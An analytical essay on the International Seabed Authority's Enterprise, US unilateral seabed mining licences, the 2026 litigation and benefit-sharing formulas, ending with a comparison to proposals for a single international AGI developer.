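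The 1994 terms also weakened the Enterprise's bargaining position. With its own capital, it could have explored a reserved area and sold a stake once it knew what was there. Instead, it could not afford its own negotiator in its dealings with Nautilus and Poland.

Still, the Agreement does not fully explain why the Enterprise has never mined. It required an interim Director-General and eight kinds of research, none of which needed a ship. The Authority let these lapse for a decade, though it could have kept them going for a few hundred thousand dollars a year. The Agreement also left the Council free to let Nautilus pay for some studies.

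The Enterprise also did not have to wait for the mining rules. Under the Secretary-General's 2013 interpretation, a joint venture limited to exploration would be enough to require the Council to consider making the Enterprise independent, and in theory so would one that only sold metals. The rules for exploring nodules have existed since 2000. If a partner and the Council had been willing, the Enterprise could have begun operating independently at any time since then, though it would still have needed someone else's money.

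### Did its members want it to mine?

The Council's decisions fit the idea that most members had other priorities. Members hesitated to approve even small sums for the Enterprise and spent much more time on rules for other miners. Developing countries were the Enterprise's main supporters, but some also had individual reasons to sponsor their own companies, and the 2013 decision helped such applicants. States with their own contractors had no commercial reason to want another competitor, although there is little direct evidence that this influenced their decisions.

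The Authority has not finished the mining rules. Delegates worked through a full draft for the first time in 2024 and were negotiating its third revision in July 2026. The open questions included environmental limits, inspections, benefit-sharing and what counts as effective control by a sponsoring state. China argued that agreeing on the rules was the best answer to companies that wanted to mine outside the Convention. Monaco thought the rules were not ready for adoption, and Britain thought a lot of work remained.

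Some governments don't want the rules to lead to mining any time soon. By the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause because scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems. These countries are a minority of the Authority's more than 170 members, but the Council tries to decide by consensus, so a determined minority can slow it down. A pause would affect the Enterprise like any other miner. It would also delay one of the two trigger events, the Council's approval of another operator's mine.

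But opposition to mining came too late to explain why the Enterprise did not mine for most of its history. When governments debated the Polish offer in 2019, their recorded objections were about money, liability and law. The complaint that the draft lacked environmental protection came from the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign group. Governments can also support both the Enterprise and a pause on mining. Monaco, for example, opposed mining without full scientific knowledge but praised Charles's research in 2026.

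The three explanations probably matter at different stages. Poor economics kept everyone from mining for decades, and the missing rules have recently made it harder to tell whether mining is still uneconomic. The 1994 terms left the Enterprise unable to explore on its own while others did. The members' lack of interest explains why it had no Director-General for ten years, a vacancy that neither metal prices nor the 1994 Agreement required.

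### Would the 1982 version have done better?

If the industrialized states had joined on the original terms and paid, the Enterprise would have had a Governing Board, a Director-General and money for staff from the beginning. It would very likely have explored some reserved areas and trained people, since organizations with much less money than a company backed by every large economy have done both.

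The 1982 Enterprise might have opened a mine that no private company would have opened. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion and earns $70 million a year before interest, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A private company that pays interest on all its capital would owe $100 million a year and lose $30 million. The Enterprise would have paid interest on only half its capital, so it would have owed $50 million a year and reported a surplus of $20 million. But the member states would have given up $50 million a year in interest on the other half, so they and the Enterprise together would still have lost $30 million a year.

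The Board and the Council might not have approved such a mine, because the statute required the Enterprise to follow sound commercial principles and the Preparatory Commission had already decided that it should wait until mining was viable. The compulsory sale of technology might not have helped much either. It covered the equipment that contractors were using in the Area. No contractor has yet run a commercial mine there, so the Enterprise could have bought only designs and prototypes that nobody had proved at full scale.

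Without the industrialized states, the 1982 version of the Enterprise would probably have done no better than the real one. Its early members would have lent $20 million towards a $1 billion mine. If those governments had honoured their promissory notes, the money could have paid for a small office and perhaps some expeditions. Many of the Authority's members have trouble paying even their ordinary dues. In July 2026, 49 of them were at least two years behind, and six had never paid anything.

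## Can the treaty keep outside miners away?

An exclusive right to a mine site has little value if others can mine there too. The Convention requires its members to respect the sites that the Authority grants or reserves, but the United States rejected it in 1982 over its mining rules and has never joined. Several companies have asked the US government, instead of the Authority, for permission to work in the Area.

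### Does the common heritage bind non-members?

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains this rule, and even governments that never joined that convention, such as the United States, generally accept it. But a treaty rule can become customary international law, which binds nearly all states, if states generally follow the rule because they believe the law requires them to. Non-members must therefore respect the Authority's exclusive control over the Area only if they have accepted it or it has become customary law.

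The American position starts from the freedom of the high seas. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join, lists navigation, fishing, laying cables and overflight as freedoms, but the list is open-ended. On this view, collecting nodules resembles fishing, and a state may allow it unless it has agreed not to. The voting record gives the position some support. The General Assembly passed the 1969 moratorium resolution by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Under the usual doctrine, a custom does not bind a state that consistently objected while it was forming.

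The opposing view is that the common heritage principle is now general law. No state voted against the Declaration of Principles in 1970, and the United States voted for it. Under Article 137 of the Convention, "no State", not just no member state, may acquire rights to minerals from the Area except under Part XI, and nobody shall recognize rights acquired any other way. In July 2026 the Authority's members reaffirmed its exclusive mandate to regulate mining in the Area, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Some lawyers even regard the principle as a peremptory norm, from which no state can exempt itself by objecting. Chile wanted the Convention to say so, but the conference agreed only that members would never amend the principle.

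Customary law is hard to prove when almost every state has joined the treaty. Members follow the Authority's rules because they promised to, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would owe without the treaty, and few non-members are left to observe. The case for custom seems strongest for the rule that no state may claim sovereignty over the Area, which the United States already accepts. It is weaker for the rule that non-members need the Authority's permission to mine, because the United States, the non-member with the greatest interest in mining, has rejected it since the 1970s.

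The American position also poses a problem for investors, because it gives a miner access to a site but no exclusive right to it. If mining is a freedom of the high seas, every other state has the same freedom, and a Chinese or Indian company may work the same site as long as it shows reasonable regard for other users.

Non-members may also owe duties that don't depend on who owns the nodules. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law binds the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental impact in advance, partly because of its own practice and its obligations under the 1958 treaty. Clouds of sediment from a mine would drift beyond the boundaries of any licence. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that the United States needs the Authority's consent, but these duties would regulate an outside mine and probably not forbid it.

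### The American law of 1980

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, while the conference was still negotiating the treaty. The Act allowed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, to license American companies to explore the deep seabed and to issue permits to mine it, though no permit could allow commercial mining before 1988. In the Act, the United States disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of it, and claimed only the power to regulate what Americans did there.

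Congress presented the Act as an interim measure until a treaty was in force. It also taxed future production at an effective rate of 0.75 per cent of the metals' value, far below what contractors would have owed under the 1982 Convention. Congress set the revenue aside for American contributions under a treaty if the United States joined one within ten years.

An American licence kept other Americans off a site but did not bind foreigners. The Act therefore let NOAA recognize the licences of "reciprocating states", which had similar laws and respected American licences in return. West Germany passed such a law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed in September 1982 on how to handle overlapping applications. In August 1984 these four and Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands signed a Provisional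 Understanding, agreeing not to license areas that belonged to one another's companies. The companies had already settled most of the boundaries among themselves. NOAA issued exploration licences to four international consortia that year.

Developing countries considered all this illegal. In 1985 the Preparatory Commission declared that it would not recognize claims to the Area made outside the Convention.

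### The Convention's counter-offer

The conference had already made investors a rival offer in 1982, the pioneer investor scheme. A pioneer could register an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres with the Preparatory Commission and gain the exclusive right to explore it, years before the Authority existed. The pioneer had to give up half of this area in stages. A state that had signed the Convention had to certify the application, so a government that wanted protection for its investors had a reason to sign.

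India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered sites in 1987. China, South Korea and a joint organization of mostly East European states followed by 1994. France and Japan belonged to both systems because they had also signed the 1984 understanding. The Soviet site overlapped with areas that the Western consortia claimed, and in August 1987 the Soviet government settled the boundaries with the consortia's home states, including the three that had refused to sign the Convention. Each side still denied that the other's claims were lawful, but in practice they avoided each other's sites.

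The American law probably made it easier for Reagan to refuse the treaty, because American companies could still get a licence at home. It also weakened the developing countries' main threat, which was that nobody could mine lawfully without their agreement. The agreements of 1982 and 1984 further strengthened the industrialized states' bargaining position, because a group of rich states that respected one another's claims looked like a workable alternative to the Convention, at least on paper.

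However, these agreements could not stop a state outside the group from licensing the same site. A promise from eight governments probably did not give the companies the secure right to a site that they wanted before investing. None of the four American licences led to a mine. Low metal prices may explain this as well as legal doubts do, and the two causes are hard to separate.

The pioneer scheme helped the developing countries by keeping the industrialized states divided. France, Japan and the Soviet Union now had registered claims that depended on the Convention, which gave them a reason to want it to succeed. But none of the four consortia registered, even though some of their partners came from states that had signed. By 1990 there were two systems, and each lacked investors that the other had. The 1994 Agreement merged them, but the United States stayed outside and never repealed the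 1980 Act.

### The Metals Company goes to Washington

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru (now Naoero) sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. In March 2025, while the Authority's Council was in session, the company announced that a third subsidiary, in the United States, would apply to mine under the 1980 Act. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

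In Executive Order 14285 of April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction (EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026)). In January 2026 NOAA changed its regulations so that it can review an application for an exploration licence together with one for a mining permit (NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining*).

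The company has applied for two areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, USA-A and USA-B. For USA-B, it wants only an exploration licence. NOAA certified that application in May 2026, meaning it found the applicant qualified. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* gives the area as about 122,000 square kilometres, with an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules. For USA-A, the company wants both an exploration licence and a mining permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), an August notice, announced that this application contained all the required information and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October.

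On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on USA-A by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision may only be on certification, which comes before the permit itself. *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (Hupp, 2026) described it that way in a summary of the company's conference call three days later. There was no news of a decision by early December.

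Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced in June that NOAA had found its exploration application in "substantial compliance", according to *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026). The US government also auctioned two leases off the coast of American Samoa on 19 November, but these cover seabed under American jurisdiction and do not yet authorize mining, according to *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), an article by the environmental group Seas At Risk.

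### The threat to the reserved areas

The outside applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the Enterprise's reserved areas, slightly more than the 75,000 that a nodule contractor may eventually keep for exploration. If the overlapping areas are as rich as USA-B, they hold about 670 million tonnes of nodules. Even if only a tenth of these were worth mining, that tenth would have supplied the Enterprise's first mine, as the negotiators planned it, for more than 20 years.

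Charles, the interim Director-General, told the International Seabed Authority in May 2026 that using these areas outside the Convention could undermine the Enterprise's future ability to take part in mining directly. Charles also warned that it would upset the balance in the treaties that is meant to give developing countries a share in mining.

The Enterprise has little besides sites to offer a partner, and a company that can get the same nodules with an American permit does not need to give the Enterprise a stake. A rival claim could hurt the Enterprise even if nobody mines the site, since a bank would hesitate to finance a joint venture where another company says it may mine. The company with the American permit would have the same problem with its own bank.

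### The inquiry and the lawsuit

The Authority cannot discipline the American subsidiary, which has no contract with it, so it has looked at the sister companies that have contracts. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, including through "direct or indirect actions" inconsistent with the Convention. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful.

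In March 2026 the Legal and Technical Commission singled out two contractors for more questions. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reproduces the questions to NORI. The Commission asked whether the company had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights under the contract, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. The last question may be the most important, because data from years of surveys under an Authority contract would be very useful in an application to NOAA.

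NORI asked in April for the legal basis of the questions and the procedure the Commission would follow. The Commission's chair answered in May that it was not in session and that she could not speak for it on her own. NORI's answers were due on 31 May. On 5 June NORI and its Tongan sister company sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg that hears disputes about the Area. These were the first contentious cases the Chamber had received. NORI, which told the judges that its history had turned "Arvid Pardo's vision into a reality", wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until a final judgment.

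The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Chamber ruled unanimously on 18 July. The Chamber could review whether the Authority had followed due process, but not how the Authority had used its discretion. The Authority had to explain its procedures and questions so that NORI could give a meaningful answer within a reasonable time. The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry, and it told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

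The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) presents the orders as a victory for the rule of law, while the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that they do not prejudge the merits. Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) concludes that the Authority kept its supervisory role but had to exercise it with safeguards, which seems right. NORI's procedural complaint was reasonable, because nobody had answered its questions before the deadline, but NORI did not get the suspension it wanted.

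The Chamber also noted that a contractor acquires no independent title to the Area's resources and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract permit. This weakens any argument that a contractor can take its rights into another legal system. But it does not settle what the United States may license, because the American subsidiary bases its claim on the 1980 Act and the United States was not a party to the case.

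### What can the members do?

So far the members have not stopped any outside applicant. No outside mine has opened either, so most of their options are untested.

The Authority could terminate the subsidiaries' contracts. At the Council's July meeting, Belgium called for investigating all legal means of enforcing the rules, and Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition wanted the Authority to suspend or end contracts if necessary. But Annex III allows termination mainly for serious, persistent and wilful violations after warnings, and the contractor must first have a chance to go to court. The Authority would also have to show that NORI itself had done something wrong, or persuade the Chamber to treat the whole corporate group as one.

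The company seems to value its contracts. It sued partly to protect NORI's contract, which would have expired on 22 July 2026. On 20 July, two days after the Chamber's order, the Council extended it for five years, according to the Pacific news service PINA. The Authority had promised the Chamber that it would treat the extension separately from the inquiry, and refusing the extension would have been hard to justify when the inquiry had not yet found anything. The parent company now has a renewed contract with the Authority and pending applications in the American system. Termination would end the contract but would not cancel an American permit, and the company would then have less reason to heed the Authority.

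Nauru and Tonga, as sponsoring states, must take reasonable steps under their own laws to make their contractors comply, and they could withdraw their sponsorship. They have no such duty for an American company. Nauru welcomed the extension of NORI's contract and told the Council that its priority was to protect its role as a sponsoring state. A small country that hopes to earn money from one contractor would give up the prospect of that income if it withdrew its sponsorship to defend the interests of all the other countries.

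Members have more influence over the businesses an outside miner needs. Article 137 forbids them to recognize the miner's title to the ore, and they could stop their own companies from supplying ships, refining the nodules or buying the metal. The Metals Company has relied on Allseas, a Swiss offshore contractor, for its collection ship and has tested smelting in Japan. Both countries are members. The seven other states that signed the 1984 understanding have all since joined the Convention, so they can hardly promise to respect American claims as they did then. In that sense, an American permit offers less protection from rivals today than it did in the 1980s.

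A boycott would have gaps, however. The 1980 Act generally requires permit holders to use American-flagged mining ships and process the nodules in the United States. Refined nickel is also hard to trace on the world market. And members would have to act against their own companies, which might risk a trade dispute with the United States.

The Council or the Assembly could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. Members discussed this in July, and Mathlouthi recommends it. The opinion would not legally bind anyone, including the United States, but it could clarify what members must do about their own suppliers and buyers, and it might worry lenders. No international court can hear a case against the United States without its consent.

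American courts do not need that consent. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of the application for USA-B, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They argue that NOAA failed to release studies and other material that the public needed in order to comment. If they win, the court might make NOAA repeat part of its review. But the claim rests on the 1980 Act's rules about public participation, and NOAA could follow those rules and still issue the licence.

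## Has any seabed wealth been shared?

The Authority has never distributed any money from seabed mining, because nobody has mined the Area commercially. Members have received training places, data and research, and they still pay the Authority's running costs. The Secretary-General prepared a revised budget of $30.7 million for 2027–2028, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### Profits and royalties

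The Convention provided two ways to raise money from the common heritage. The Enterprise would pass on profits from its mines, and contractors would pay fees and royalties (a percentage of the value of their metal).

A profitable mine owned by the Enterprise would probably have brought in more money to share than a contractor's mine. If a mine made $100 million in a year, the Authority's side would get all of it if the Enterprise owned the mine outright, but $5 million with the 5 per cent stake in the 2018 Polish draft. The 1994 Agreement left the Enterprise without the capital to own a mine, however, so almost any money to share will have to come from contractors.

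Members have not settled what contractors will pay. The 1994 Agreement requires payments that are fair to both the contractor and the Authority. The International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) compared four options, some of which include an "equalization measure", an extra charge meant for contractors that pay little tax to governments. Most forecasts use rates from a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the Authority. Under these rates, a contractor would pay 2 per cent of the value of its metal for the first five years of production and 6 per cent after that. The comparable charge in the 1982 Convention was 5 per cent, rising to 12.

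The Authority would first use this money to cover its own expenses, then pay into the economic assistance fund for mineral exporters. It might also finance the Enterprise. Only the remainder would be available for members to share.

The Authority also has to pass on payments that coastal states owe under Article 82 when they exploit the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. That seabed is outside the Area, so the Authority must keep the money separate.

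### Training, data and research

Contractors offer training places to people from developing countries, and the Authority publishes environmental data from the contractors' expeditions in a database called DeepData. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) counts these as benefits to humanity, along with scientific cooperation and environmental protection. It adds that a legal regime that prevents unrestrained exploitation is itself a benefit. This is reasonable, but a ban on mining would provide the same benefit.

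It is hard to say how much the training has achieved. In July 2026 the African Group asked for an assessment of who had received the training, by region and gender, and whether it had left their countries with lasting skills. Tonga and others mentioned problems with how candidates were selected. Many governments praised the programmes, but the number of training places is a poor measure of whether a country can take part in seabed mining or supervise it.

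The research has gaps too. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists, told the Council that some contractors sample their areas more intensively than others, which leaves holes in the baseline data. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission called some of the contractors' studies excellent, but said many contractors needed to explain better how their work would support environmental assessments. Exploration has also slowed recently, so there will presumably be fewer expeditions to learn from.

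### Dividing by population and income

The Finance Committee has been working on rules for sharing money since 2018. It considered three formulas, all based on a country's population and its income per head. The version that came out best in the Authority's tests of inequality and welfare works as follows:

1. Take the member's share of the total population of all members.
2. Multiply it by the average income per head of all members, divided by the member's own income per head.
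3. Take the square root. This is the member's weight.
4. Divide the weight by the sum of all members' weights to get the member's share.

The average income and the total population affect every weight equally, so they cancel out. For a simple example, one can therefore take the square root of population in millions divided by income in thousands of dollars. Suppose that four imaginary members share $14.1 million:

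| Member | Population | Income per head | Weight | Share | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and poor | 200 million | $2,000 | 10 | 70.9% | $10 million | $0.05 |
| Large and richer | 80 million | $20,000 | 2 | 14.2% | $2 million | $0.025 |
| Small and poor | 8 million | $2,000 | 2 | 14.2% | $2 million | $0.25 |
| Tiny island | 80,000 | $8,000 | 0.1 | 0.7% | $100,000 | $1.25 |

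Without the square root, the large poor country would get about 93 per cent and the island about $1,300. The square root moves money from the most populous poor countries to smaller ones. The International Seabed Authority calculated that India would receive 27.72 per cent without the square root and 7.23 per cent with it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would get 3.50 per cent with the square root, China 3.34 per cent, Tuvalu 0.0125 per cent and Monaco 0.0001 per cent.

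Whether this is fair depends on what the money is for. If all people own the seabed together, everyone should arguably get the same amount. If the aim is to reduce poverty, poor people should get more. Neither idea justifies giving people in the small poor country five times as much as equally poor people in the large one. The best defence is probably that the Authority's members are states, and small states would have little reason to accept a formula that gave them almost nothing.

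### How much would there be?

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (February 2026) estimates what individual countries might receive. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the paper, and it concludes that a moratorium is the most coherent position. But most of its inputs come from the other side of the debate. It uses the MIT model, a 2023 article by Daniel Wilde and colleagues that applied the model to two mines, and a sharing formula from a 2025 report that the Authority commissioned from the economist Dale Squires.

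The estimate assumes six nodule mines in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031. Each would eventually raise 3 million dry tonnes of nodules a year. The authors multiplied Wilde's figures for two mines by three and applied the royalties of 2 and 6 per cent. They then subtracted $13 million a year for the Authority's expenses and a quarter of the royalties for countries that seabed mining harms. The results are in millions of 2018 dollars per year:

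| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metal sold | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Brazil | 2.33 | 12.17 | 23.64 |
| Average African member | 0.34 | 1.78 | 3.45 |
| Zambia | 0.28 | 1.46 | 2.84 |
| Average Pacific island member | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Fiji | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Zambia's payment would start at about 0.001 per cent of its GDP and rise to 0.014 per cent. The Marshall Islands would at first receive $11,000 a year, compared with the average of $31 million a year it has earned from tuna fishing fees.

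The Authority had already conceded in its 2022 brief that in the early years of mining, the returns to a large number of countries would be "very small". Wilde and colleagues concluded that the total would be around 0.001 per cent of members' combined national income. Analysts on both sides thus expect small payments, though they disagree about what this implies.

The figures for individual countries are less reliable than the totals. Squires wanted to give more to countries that are poor because of circumstances they can't control. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet multiply the cube roots of three numbers: population share, a UN index of vulnerability, and the income that a statistical model predicts from a country's circumstances. According to their annex, a higher predicted income means a larger share, which is the opposite of how the Authority's 2022 formula works. Their data table also lists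 total national income instead of income per head, which would make the shares of small countries too low. The results look odd in ways consistent with these problems. For example, Nigeria gets 2.7 per cent and Brazil 3.3, although Nigeria has more people and is much poorer.

Under the 2022 formula, the same pool of money would give the Democratic Republic of the Congo about $2.5 million a year in the first period instead of $0.9 million. But no formula can make the pool larger. If roughly 170 members split it equally, each would get about $410,000 a year at first and $4.2 million later.

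Other assumptions affect the size of the pool:

- **Timing.** With the mining rules unfinished, no mine is likely to open in 2028. A delay would postpone the payments without necessarily making them smaller.
- **Prices.** Multiplying two mines by three assumes that the extra metal doesn't lower prices. At full production, the estimate implies about $890 of metal per tonne of nodules in 2018 dollars, or $1,140 in 2025 dollars. Nickel and copper at early 2026 prices come to only about $355 at Staats's grades, so much of the value would have to come from manganese and cobalt. Wilde and colleagues thought even two mines could push down the price of manganese.
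- **Royalties.** If the later rate were 12 per cent, as in 1982, and the mines opened anyway, the average African member would get about $7 million a year instead of $3.4 million.
- **The Enterprise.** The estimate sets aside nothing for it. If the Authority used the shared money to buy the Enterprise a $1 billion mine, this would take about 14 years at the initial rate.

The study also notes that contractors would keep 98 per cent of revenue in the first period. As it acknowledges, they would have to pay for ships, processing plants and all their other costs out of that revenue, so the figure is a poor measure of who gains from mining.

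More seriously, some developing countries could lose more than they receive. In July 2026 Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic report that estimated mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production. The fund for affected countries would have about $240 million a year in the last period of the Greenpeace-commissioned estimate. The two studies may assume different amounts of mining, so this comparison is rough. But Pew Charitable Trusts told the Council that, on the economic report's figures, developing countries would lose more than the Authority would take in.

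### A common fund

If most payments would be tiny, members could pool the money instead. The Finance Committee has considered this since about 2020, first as the Seabed Sustainability Fund and now as the Common Heritage Fund. The fund would pay for research, training and similar projects. It could also save part of the income for later generations, who own the seabed as much as the present one does. Some governments also wanted it to cover climate change and infectious diseases.

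In July 2025 the Assembly asked for a fuller design of a common heritage fund, "as one of the possible ways" of sharing income. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report that the consultant Cooper prepared for the Authority in response, proposes two kinds of grant. The first would pay for projects in individual countries. Each eligible member would have an amount reserved for it under a formula based on population, income and vulnerability, but would have to submit an acceptable project to get any of it. A fifth of the money for country projects would go to proposals with exceptional impact. The second kind of grant would support regional training and research centres.

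Pooling the money in a fund makes sense when the sums are this small. Under the 2022 formula, Tuvalu's share of $70 million would be about $8,800 a year, which is less than the $15,000 Cooper would offer an applicant to prepare a proposal. The same $70 million could pay for a substantial research programme. *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* (Gu, 2026) adds that a fund would reduce the risk of governments misusing the money, for example to pay for armed conflict.

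However, Gu worries that the Authority would control money that the Convention's drafters meant for poorer states and peoples. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that members would turn from owners into applicants, and that the countries best at writing applications would benefit most. Cooper's preparation grants would partly address this, but the amount reserved for each country would be a maximum, so a country with no successful project would get nothing. Spending on research and training could also subsidize the mining industry. African states have opposed using the fund to repair environmental damage, which they consider the contractors' responsibility.

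### Must the sharing rules come first?

The lawyers Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority cannot approve a mine until it has decided how to share the benefits, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, a trade-press report. The Convention requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, and states cannot judge whether it will until they know who gets what. Gu also calls the sharing rules a prerequisite.

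If the argument is right, the procedure makes this a serious obstacle. The Council can apply new mining rules provisionally before the Assembly approves them, but it can only recommend rules for sharing benefits. The Council must agree on that recommendation by consensus, after hearing from the Finance Committee.

Mining companies and some states reply that the mining rules are enough. Under Article 140, the Authority "shall provide for" equitable sharing, but the article sets no date. The Authority could presumably collect royalties and hold them until members agreed on a formula. The 1994 Agreement also allows a state to press for a decision on a mine before the mining rules are complete, which is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement to finish the sharing rules first. So I think the legal argument is plausible but far from certain, and no court has ruled on it.

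The Council did not settle the sharing rules in July 2026. Costa Rica, Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and others wanted to study every option and have rules in place before mining began. Canada and Argentina proposed a presentation of the options in 2027, while the African Group and China wanted the Finance Committee to draft the rules. The Council also failed to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, which would help decide which exporters deserve compensation, and postponed that question until 2027.

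### Shares of an unknown sum

Members have to negotiate over shares without knowing whether there will be anything to share. With six mines at full production, India would get about $197 million a year without the square root in the formula and $51 million with it. If no mine opens, it would get nothing under either version. Each government can already work out which formula it prefers from its own population and income. If governments couldn't do this, the uncertainty about mining might make compromise easier. As it is, few have much reason to concede anything for a payment that may never come.

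If members wait for the first profits before deciding how to divide the money, the first contracts could already have limited the amount available for decades, because the Authority cannot raise their rates on its own.

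## How like the Enterprise is an exclusive AI developer?

Under proposals for an exclusive AI developer, one international body would do the work itself and everyone else would have to stop. The Group of 77 wanted roughly the same arrangement for seabed mining in 1974. These proposals go further than the Convention, which never gave the Enterprise an exclusive right to mine.

### Two designs for a single developer

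*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would run the world's only advanced AI facility. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the work people do. Training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be illegal outside MAGIC, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴. Member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse larger training runs. They would also check each other's enforcement and block exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

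MAGIC's researchers would begin with provably safe models that match existing ones, and build more capable ones only if that worked. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

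The paper explicitly sets political feasibility aside and has no voting rules, budget or formula for dividing the benefits. The Latin American draft of 1971 similarly left the Enterprise's structure unspecified, and states took eleven years to agree on one.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a detailed design, though he warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models on their own nor attack members, would share 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals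 could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year, the equal part alone would give each of 190 countries about $26 million. An equal split of the seabed royalties would give each member about $4.2 million a year, and only if six mines reached full production.

Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, MacAskill wants two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). However, the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the voting shares would make up 77 per cent of the equity. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would then have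 67.5 per cent of the votes, and under the draft it could take even major decisions alone.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

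It is less clear how exclusive the project would be. In the main text, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty allows them to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the models will not be able to automate much of AI research. The project would then both develop AI and license others to do so, which is closer to the parallel system of 1982 than to the single operator that developing countries had wanted.

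### Proposals that need no such operator

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a model in which companies go on developing AI, but people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. Rival states could each buy up to perhaps 20 per cent, which might make them less eager to race or to sabotage the leader. The plan relies mostly on existing corporate law, so it could start without a treaty. Bostrom offers it as an option to compare with others and does not claim much confidence in it.

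Wide ownership would not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, if 0.1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 0.1 per cent could outvote everybody else. Bostrom argues that the plan would still be more equal than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. The improvement would be small, since he puts the Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality, at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans.

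The open investment plan works with several competing companies or with one. Bostrom notes that the US government could license a single company and ban the rest.

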